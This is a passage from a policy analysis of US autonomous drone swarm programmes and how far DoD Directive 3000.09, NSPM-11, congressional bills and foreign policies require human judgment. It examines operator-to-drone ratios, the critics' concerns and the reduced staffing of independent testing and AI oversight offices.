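| November 2025, Hegseth | None | None | None; speed of delivery only | Faster purchasing |
| January 2026, Donovan | "The system", always | None | None, but a faster tempo | Fleets under one commander's orders |
| January 2026, Michael | None | None | None | Fielding after successful trials |
| 19 November 2026, Department of War | One operator directing a mixed fleet | One person, but no number of vehicles | None | Drones used "in mass" |
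| 30 November 2026, West and Strasiser | None | None | None | Building and sustaining forces cheaply |

None of these officials promised that a human would decide on each weapon or each engagement. Donovan promised understanding and Hicks promised responsibility, and a commander could provide both for a whole mission.

### The exact wording of the human judgment standard

When asked about human control, officials usually cite Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to "be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise" appropriate levels of human judgment.

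The design rule requires that a weapon "allow" human judgment, so a designer can comply by building a system that lets an operator judge every target, even if a commander then gives that operator too many drones to have time to do it. A separate paragraph requires the commander to use the weapon "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Assigning a reckless number of vehicles to each operator could therefore still break the rules, but because they set no limit, somebody would have to argue that the number showed a lack of care.

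The requirements for controls are more relevant to supervising many drones. The display must be easy for trained people to understand, show the system's status clearly, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off, so that operators can make informed decisions about targets. A display that meets these requirements for one drone might not meet them for fifty if fifty status reports on one screen are too many to read.

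Changing the number of vehicles per operator doesn't clearly trigger a new review. An approved autonomous weapon must go back to senior officials if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Moving from five drones per operator to fifty isn't on that list, although the new software this needs might count as a change of algorithm.

The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons from the senior review if they defend a base or a crewed ship against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and select objects, not people, as targets. The department has therefore accepted that many incoming missiles can arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. It made no similar exemption for attacking with large numbers of drones.

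Department officials have interpreted the policy fairly consistently. Michael Horowitz, then head of the Pentagon office responsible for it, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. Before the department revised the directive, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in department policy. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that, in practice, a human must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

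### Has a new version replaced it?

President Trump's order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), set a 90-day deadline for a rewrite, which ran out on 3 September 2026. The order also requires a yearly review. No public sign of a new version had appeared by early December, so the 2023 wording is most likely still in force.

A 2023 law requires the secretary to notify Congress's defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain why, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A later law requires a yearly report through 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed.

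Trump's memorandum gives mixed signals about the rewrite. He wants AI adopted faster and blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". He also requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be controllable, which he defines as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it as needed. Applied strictly to a swarm, this would require continuing supervision, arguably a firmer requirement than "appropriate" judgment. But "as needed" lets officials decide that a half-hour flight needs none. The phrase "human judgment" does not appear in the memorandum.

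Democrats in Congress worry that the rewrite will weaken human input, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Tan wants the department to update its definitions without overhauling them. CSIS would go further and extend the definition of an autonomous weapon beyond the drone to any software that selects targets and directs drones to attack them. Reviewers of that software would find it hard to avoid asking how many drones each person will run, which they have little reason to ask when they review one drone at a time.

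The Senate committee's draft defense bill is more detailed than the directive. It would require adequate monitoring data for the people in control, a fail-safe that lets them take over manually, and records of the data and logic behind each target choice. It would also create a database of failures and near misses. The Arms Control Association's account of the bill includes no limit on vehicles per operator and no minimum decision time. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more discretion, and Congress may not pass either version as written.

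### The international declaration, and Britain and China

The United States also leads the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement from 2023 that dozens of governments have endorsed. The Congressional Research Service lists it among the commitments against which Congress could judge Replicator. Governments that endorse the declaration agree to keep military AI within a responsible human chain of command, to train people to understand its limits, and to be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. These commitments concern organisations and system design, and do not limit how many drones one person may supervise.

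Britain's position is similar but more explicit about supervision. In its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that find and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". It added that real-time supervision could sometimes be an unnecessary constraint, such as when a ship is defending itself against hypersonic missiles.

In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, China said the features of unacceptable autonomous weapons include having no human involvement throughout their use and being impossible to stop once started. A swarm of any size would fall outside that description if a person launched it and could switch it off. In his memorandum, Trump accuses America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but none of the three governments' written policies specifies a number of vehicles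 per operator.

### The critics, and the officials' reply

Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, a campaign group that wants international limits on autonomous weapons, objected before Hicks announced the programme. According to Klare, she told *The New York Times* on 27 August 2023 that "outsourcing killing to machines" crossed a moral line. Her objection would apply even to a single drone that picks its own target, though in her view more drones make the wrong larger.

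Other critics worry specifically about the number of drones. Experts interviewed for *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) expected faster data processing and direct communication between machines to push people into supervisory roles, above all if militaries used lethal drones in swarms. On this view, operators could lose control without anyone deciding to remove them, because the attack would move too fast for them to make use of their screen and stop button. The queueing arithmetic in the previous section supports this for attacks in which many drones find targets at once.

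Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the wording, arguing that the department had missed an opportunity in 2023 to clear up an ambiguity that had been in the text since 2012.

Officials reply that people can exercise judgment when they design, authorise and launch a weapon. This is a serious answer, because armies already fire missiles that nobody can recall, and few people would say that no human decided on those attacks. A commander with forty minutes to study an inlet may well judge better than an operator with three seconds per target. The word "appropriate" is also sensible, since a drone hunting submarines far out at sea needs less watching than one over a town.

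But human judgment at each of those stages can be limited. Designers decide what the software will treat as a rocket launcher without knowing which road the weapon will fly over. Senior officials review a type of weapon, perhaps years before anyone uses it. Only the commander at launch knows the place and the day, and the commander's judgment becomes less useful as the scene changes or the list of targets grows. The officials' reply is therefore strongest for short flights against a few well-studied targets and weakest for a long search over a populated area.

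The critics and the officials can both be right about the same attack, because the commander may have made a real decision about it even if the operator watching the screen half an hour later may not really be supervising it.

### Who would check an assurance?

If people exercise most of their judgment before launch, they depend on the weapon to behave as they expected afterwards. According to the Department of Defense's summary, the directive therefore requires a weapon to have shown adequate performance and reliability under realistic conditions. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently checks such claims by assessing whether new weapons work before they reach the troops.

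In May 2025 Hegseth ordered that office to cut its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support within seven days, which he expected to save $300 million a year. Staffing had risen to 45 by September 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) findings that Scanlon describes, published in June 2026. The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025.

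The office thus faced a problem similar to the drone operator's, with more to oversee per person. It went from about two programmes per civilian position to almost four, even though it dropped more than ninety programmes. The comparison is rough because it leaves out contractors and military staff, but counting the lost contractors would make the increase look larger.

The office's oversight is most limited for the Pentagon's fastest purchases. In February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 projects on a streamlined purchasing route called the middle tier. Its staff warned GAO that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required testing. Under the directive, the office approves test plans for major programmes and any others it takes under oversight, and a batch of drones at a few thousand dollars each may not fall into either group.

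Even with less independent testing, the services still run their own tests, but they are also the organisations trying to meet the delivery dates.

Other offices likely to do the checking are also short of staff. The Pentagon office that has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). In October GAO reported that AI projects don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines. The projects it surveyed included some for target recognition, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). An operator with many drones depends on target recognition more than on almost anything else.

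The Senate committee's bill would make the testing office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as intended against enemies who adapt. In the same year, the Pentagon's budget request proposed cutting the office's funds by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

Even a fully staffed office would need a specific claim to test. If an official said that one operator could supervise twenty armed drones, testers could assign twenty to a tired operator at the end of a shift, jam half the links, add decoys and count the mistakes. They can't design that test around a promise that the human will always have "a clear understanding", because it doesn't include a number of drones.
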